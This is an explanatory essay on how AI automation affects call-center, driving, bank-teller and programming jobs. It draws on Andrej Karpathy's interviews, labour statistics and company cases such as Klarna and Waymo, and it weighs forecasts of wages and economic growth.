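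The fall is still far smaller than the 80/20 split would cause. In the version with equal calls and extra supervisors, 8% of the jobs disappear for every 10% of calls that AI takes, so a 5.3% fall would mean that AI had taken about 7% of the work. The true share is probably higher if demand for support kept growing, but AI clearly does far less than 80% of the work in most of the world's call centers.

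Revelio Labs reports that TP, a global call-center company, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Both companies have reason to impress investors with these targets.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that customer-service employment will keep declining to 2034 while total employment grows by 3.1%, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* cites CMP Research's count of 2,595,750 frontline customer-contact workers in 2025, already below the Bureau's projection for 2034. However, Simple AI sells automation to call centers, and CMP and the Bureau may define these workers differently.

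Most people who leave call centers have not moved up. In the middle-income countries Revelio examined, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Several of those jobs share the features on Karpathy's list, so some of these workers may face the same problem again.

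### Growth in the Philippines

The Philippines, which along with India is one of the two largest centers of outsourced work, looks like a counterexample. Its contact-center and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their workforce to 1.68 million, according to industry-association figures in The Straits Times. Their workforce grew by nearly 4% while the global total was falling.

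The two trends are compatible. Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries, and a company that cuts costs can automate some calls and send others to Manila. AI may also make it easier to move calls offshore. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier, and the article cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. Sanas, a start-up whose software changes the accents of offshore agents, says it has helped create thousands of jobs in India. If this explanation is right, Philippine growth shows that the remaining human work is moving, but it is weak evidence of how much of that work AI could do.

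The Philippine total covers back-office work as well as phone calls, so it may hide losses among call-center agents. J.C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, says companies can cut some positions while adding others, and hiring might have been stronger without AI. The industry has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million at best. Punongbayan thinks this looks partly like a correction of ambitious expectations and doesn't by itself show that AI is hurting employment. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (June 2026) reported that automation had begun to replace some tasks that workers in both countries used to handle.

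### Companies that hired people back

Karpathy also expected some companies to replace agents with AI, then pull back and rehire some of them. He said he would wait a year or two before judging. Patel replied that this was already happening, and the best-known cases do predate the interview.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. In an interview that Bloomberg published on 8 May 2025, five months before Karpathy's prediction, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost. He said the result was "lower quality" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

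The hiring that headlines called a reversal consisted of two freelance agents in a pilot that let people choose their own hours, according to Fortune. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company hoped workers on such terms would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" it outsourced. Much of the plan was therefore to replace one group of people with another. Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left. Siemiatkowski denied that the company was turning away from AI, according to Mousicos (2025), in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*.

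Klarna's figures also show that a share of "volume" can be misleading. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* says that the assistant handled 75% of customer chats, close to Karpathy's 80%. If that was the work of 700 agents and all chats were alike, the other 25% would have needed about 230 people. Yet Klarna still outsourced work to a few thousand people. Some of them presumably answered phone calls and emails that the 75% doesn't count. The chats left to people were probably also much longer, since the assistant took the easy ones. The technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested it, called it "a filter to get to customer support."

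Commonwealth Bank of Australia retreated more clearly. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank's union objected that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, said the jobs had not been redundant and let the staff keep them. This too came about two months before Karpathy's prediction.

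Both cases predate his forecast, so they can't confirm it, but they make it plausible because managers at both companies saw the drawbacks of removing people only after they had decided to do it. The period of a year or two that he gave runs from October 2026 to October 2027, so it has only just begun. Any rehiring up to the middle of 2026 was too small to stop the decline in Revelio's global total. At Klarna, automation kept advancing after the supposed reversal. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 the company said its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

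How long the rehired workers stay depends on why companies wanted them back. *Where will call center workers go* gives two reasons: the technology was not ready, and customers strongly prefer people. That preference could protect some jobs indefinitely, at least where customers will pay to talk to a person. Jobs that exist because AI still makes mistakes will last only until it stops making them. That may take a while if Karpathy is right that each further step in reliability takes as much work as the one before.

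## How partial automation becomes fuller: self-driving cars, programming and wages

Karpathy's view that reliability improves slowly comes from his five years working on self-driving at Tesla. He told Patel that demonstrations of the technology go back to the 1980s, citing a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself in 1986. Around 2014 a friend at Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, gave him a ride around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 he said it was still "nowhere near done", because he counts it as done only when people no longer need a driver's licence.

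Karpathy calls this a demo-to-product gap. A demo that works once on a chosen route still has to become a product that works wherever customers take it. The delay is longest where failure can do serious harm. He includes professional software in this group, since one mistake can expose the Social Security numbers of millions of people.

### The march of nines

Software has one nine of reliability if it gets 90% of cases right, two nines at 99% and three at 99.9%. Karpathy claims that every nine takes the same amount of work. He recalled that his team at Tesla achieved two or three nines in about five years, or roughly two years each. This estimate is a rough recollection of one project, and the time per nine could shrink if AI did more of the engineering.

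Applied to 10,000 cases, the claim gives these numbers:

| Reliability | Cases left for people | Cases this step takes from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 900 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90 |

Each row takes the same effort, but the first removes ten times as much human work as the second. An office with 100 people on these cases would need only ten after the first nine (90% automated). The second nine (99%) would take just as long to build and would replace only nine more workers. A job can therefore lose most of its workers early and still be many years from full automation, if demand stays the same and the remaining cases take no longer than the others.

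This also assumes that the software can flag the cases it will get wrong. If it can't, someone has to watch all 10,000, and even 99% reliability saves little labour. Early robotaxis worked this way, with a safety driver in every car. Radiology is similar as long as a physician has to read every scan. Job losses in such work would come late and perhaps suddenly, once employers and regulators agree that nobody needs to watch.

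### The people behind driverless cars

Karpathy told Patel that an empty driver's seat is a little deceptive, because remote staff help the cars. "We haven't actually removed the person," he said, only moved them out of sight. He admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's system and was partly guessing.

Waymo (2026) has since reported that in February it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The cars gave over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers. If a taxi driver gives two rides an hour, the same number of rides would take about 5,000 full-time drivers, so remote assistance would need about 6% of the labour that driving would. Waymo also needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

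Karpathy was right that people remain involved, but there are few of them for the amount of driving, and they do a different job. Waymo's remote workers advise the cars without steering them, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some work in the Philippines, which already handles many of the world's outsourced calls. Tesla told Senator Edward Markey, who investigated seven companies, that its remote workers occasionally drive cars at up to 10 mph (techyes, 2026). The companies would not disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders can't work out how many nines of reliability they have reached.

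Other parts of Karpathy's description have aged. He said that Waymo had very few cars and was not economical. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It is less clear whether Waymo has become economical. It gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). As the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars also keep meeting rare situations they aren't prepared for, which are the ones the later nines have to cover (The Star, 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*).

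Waymo also disputes that partial automation grows into full automation. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that in August 2026 Waymo called the idea of developing a driver-assistance system into a self-driving one a "false summit". Tesla is taking that route, and Karpathy, who helped build its system, told Patel he considered its strategy more scalable. Waymo has an obvious interest in disagreeing. But if it is right, companies can't always reach full automation by moving an autonomy slider a little further each year, because a system designed around a human who can take over may need a different design once nobody can.

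### Patel's objections, and what Karpathy conceded

Patel gave two reasons why automating office work might not take as long as automating driving. Much of the decade went into teaching cars to perceive the world and respond sensibly to something unfamiliar, such as a person waving them down the road. Today's general models already have much of that ability, so adapting one to a new field might be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. He also pointed out that every extra robotaxi is an expensive car, while another copy of a model costs little to run.

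Karpathy was not sure about the first point, saying that language models are still fallible and have many gaps, and that nobody knows exactly how much they provide without extra work. He agreed almost completely with the second. He said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and that he expected industry to adopt purely digital systems much faster.

That concession matters a lot for jobs, since call center work and programming are entirely digital. Being cheap to copy doesn't make a model more reliable, so the march of nines could still delay a good product. But once a product is good enough, a company could roll it out to all its workers within weeks, whereas Waymo has to buy and equip each car.

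Karpathy then turned to delays that have little to do with engineering. Insurers and courts have to work out who pays when something goes wrong, and the public has to tolerate the technology. People have put traffic cones on Waymo's cars, and he asked what the equivalent would be in office work. One answer is the licensing and billing rules in radiology, though call centers have far fewer such rules.

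In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Karpathy's estimate that agents able to work like an employee are about a decade away. Karpathy based that estimate partly on his 15 years of watching predictions in the field. Mowshowitz thinks the next ten years of AI will not resemble the last ten, because investment has grown enormously and AI already speeds up AI research.

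### Whether pay rises before it collapses

Patel suggested that if the middle stage lasts for years, pay might rise and then collapse. When AI does 99% of a job, the last 1% delays everything else, so the people who can do it become extremely valuable. Their pay climbs until AI learns that part too, and then falls "just like that."

Patel said he was speculating, and he limited the argument to workers who are hard to replace, such as those with years of special training. It would not apply to a safety driver in a robotaxi. Karpathy called it an interesting question but did not accept that it was happening in radiology.

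The argument holds only if demand is strong and skills are scarce. Suppose 1,000 specialists handle a million cases a year, and AI takes over 90% of the work on each case. Each specialist can then handle ten times as many cases. If demand triples, 300 of them can do all the work, so 1,000 trained people compete for 300 jobs. Their pay would probably fall long before automation reached 99%. Pay rises only if demand grows faster than output per worker and newcomers can't train quickly. Radiologists have benefited from both, mostly for reasons other than AI, but routine call-center workers have neither.

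### Bank tellers before and after 2010

On No Priors in March 2026, Karpathy used bank tellers, a well-known test case for the idea that work grows first and shrinks later. People feared that cash machines would replace tellers, he said, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

The history supports him only in part. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of US tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. But Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, and says cash machines became widespread in the 1980s. If both are right, most of the growth came before cash machines became widespread. After that, new branches only made up for the drop in tellers per branch, a weaker result than the one Karpathy described.

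The decline came later. The think tank Brookings counted 472,000 tellers in 2018 and remarked on how well the job had survived. By 2025 there were 339,200, or 28% fewer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page, which projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Estimates of the decline since 2010 vary with the starting figure. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts it at nearly 30%, while starting from the Ford School's figure of 600,000 gives 43%.

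Tellers kept their jobs for a long time, then lost many of them, mainly because of mobile banking rather than better cash machines. Schickling explains that a cash machine automated one task, whereas mobile banking automated the whole trip to the bank. The share of customers who called branches their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. A 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink ones also contributed to the shift.

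Schickling thinks AI is still in its "ATM phase". He wrote in August 2026 that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI had generally kept pace with employment in other occupations or grown faster, and that the slowdown in hiring was broad. But bank tellers had about three decades, most of a career, between the spread of cash machines and the decline in their jobs. Fortune (2026) argues that new demand takes time to appear and that AI is moving much faster than that.

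### Karpathy's changed view of coding agents

Programming is the best current test of these arguments, and Karpathy's view of it changed within months. In October 2025 he told Patel that you wouldn't give AI agents an employee's work because "they just don't work". He said they couldn't remember what you told them, were poor at using a computer and lacked intelligence. He had just written nanochat, a small working imitation of ChatGPT, and had found agents of little use except for standard code.

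About two months later he changed his mind. At an event on 20 April 2026 he described December as a clear break, according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). Before then he often had to correct agents' code. With the newest models "the chunks just came out fine," so he asked for larger ones, and eventually he could not remember his last correction. On No Priors he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December.

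He also left an agent to improve a small training program overnight. He had already tuned it by hand, with two decades of experience, but the agent found settings he had missed. He concluded that he should stop being the bottleneck.

These are one expert's experiences with his own projects, where nobody else suffers if something breaks. They also don't show that agents can do everything an employee does. At the April event he still compared agents to interns and said people must supply judgment and oversight. When he built MenuGen, an app that shows pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu, his agent matched payments to user accounts by email address. Anyone who paid with a different address from the one on their account would have lost their credits.

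Still, a forecast of ten years of gradual improvement fits badly with a change this large in two months. Progress on a task may be slow for years and then reach a point where people stop checking every result, which is when automation starts to save labour.

Karpathy says he had an AI model write *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) from the transcript of his April talk and his earlier posts, and that he read the result and found no glaring mistakes. Some of its neater phrases, such as its description of the programmer as "an orchestrator of agents", are therefore the model's wording, which he approved.

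### Why programming moved first

Karpathy's explanation is verifiability. In November 2025 he set out three conditions for a model to learn a task by practising it: the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and have each one scored automatically. Programming meets all three, because a computer can run the code, check whether it passes its tests, and repeat this thousands of times without harming anyone. A car can practise in simulation, but its mistakes on real roads can hurt people.

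In April he added that a task also has to interest the AI companies. He said GPT-4 improved at chess, for example, largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data to its training. He also noted that leading models could restructure 100,000 lines of code and still advise a person to walk, without the car, to a car wash 50 metres away.

Karpathy said that everything is automatable in the end, and that almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of AI models judge a piece of writing. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* takes this to mean that verifiability mainly sets the order in which work is automated, which is a fair reading. Even programming is only partly verifiable, as the payment bug in MenuGen shows, because code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

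### Whether cheap software creates jobs for programmers

On No Priors, Karpathy was cautiously hopeful about software engineers in the near term. He argued that software has been scarce because it was expensive, so a lower price should greatly increase demand, as the Jevons paradox predicts. He was gloomier about the longer term, recalling that he used to tell colleagues at OpenAI that if they succeeded, they would all be out of a job.

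His own app, MenuGen, suggests one way the hope could fail. After building it, he saw that a person could give a photo of the menu to an AI model, which would draw the dishes onto the photo, and he concluded that his app "shouldn't exist". Mobile banking did something similar to bank branches. Cheaper programming leads to more software, but a model that does the task directly removes the need for some of it. Demand for what software does could then soar without creating many jobs for programmers.

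Early figures give some support to the hopeful case. In early 2026, job postings for software engineers on Indeed were up 11% from a year earlier, according to Citadel Securities figures cited by Fortune (2026). More postings don't necessarily mean more jobs, but they don't suggest a collapse.

Demand for software may have to grow a great deal to keep the same number of engineers busy. At the April event Karpathy said that people who are very good at directing agents speed up by far more than ten times. He offered no measurements, and he was describing the best users, not the average engineer. But even if output per engineer rose only fivefold, demand would have to rise fivefold too.

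### Whether growth stays near 2%

In the October interview, Karpathy expected economic growth to stay near 2% a year as automation advanced, while Patel, who regards true AGI as labour itself, imagined something like 20%. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in less than four years at 20%.

Patel pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10% a year for decades because they had many capable people and relatively little capital. He also compared AI to a skilled immigrant, who finds a job or starts a company without waiting for society to work out where they fit. One weakness of the Shenzhen comparison is that the city could adopt technology already developed elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do. Patel partly acknowledged this when he called Shenzhen's growth catch-up growth.

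When Patel cited the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, Karpathy said he was a bit suspicious of the records from before it, but had no strong opinion. Mowshowitz finds the 2% forecast hard to believe if AI can do any digital task as well as a person.

A rough calculation gives a result between the two. Suppose digital work makes up 20% of the economy, Karpathy's upper guess, and becomes ten times as productive while everything else stays the same. Work that took 100 hours now takes 82, two of them digital. If people keep wanting digital and other work in the same proportions, and displaced office workers move into the remaining jobs, output rises by about 22%. Spread over ten years, that gain would add two percentage points a year to growth, doubling Karpathy's rate. Spread over thirty years, it would add only 0.7 points a year, which would be hard to notice. The calculation leaves out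 new inventions by AI, which are a large part of Patel's case.

Growth near 2% today can't settle the argument, because Patel was talking about AI that fully replaces a person. If Karpathy is right, companies will still need people to direct and check their agents, and even the loss of whole occupations will barely show up in GDP. If Patel is right, AI systems will find useful work and start businesses without waiting for people to reorganise around them, and growth will rise well above its usual range. The need for human attention is likely to change before GDP does. In August 2026, Wilmers and colleagues found that attention was the bottleneck at Anthropic, so Karpathy's description still fitted there.
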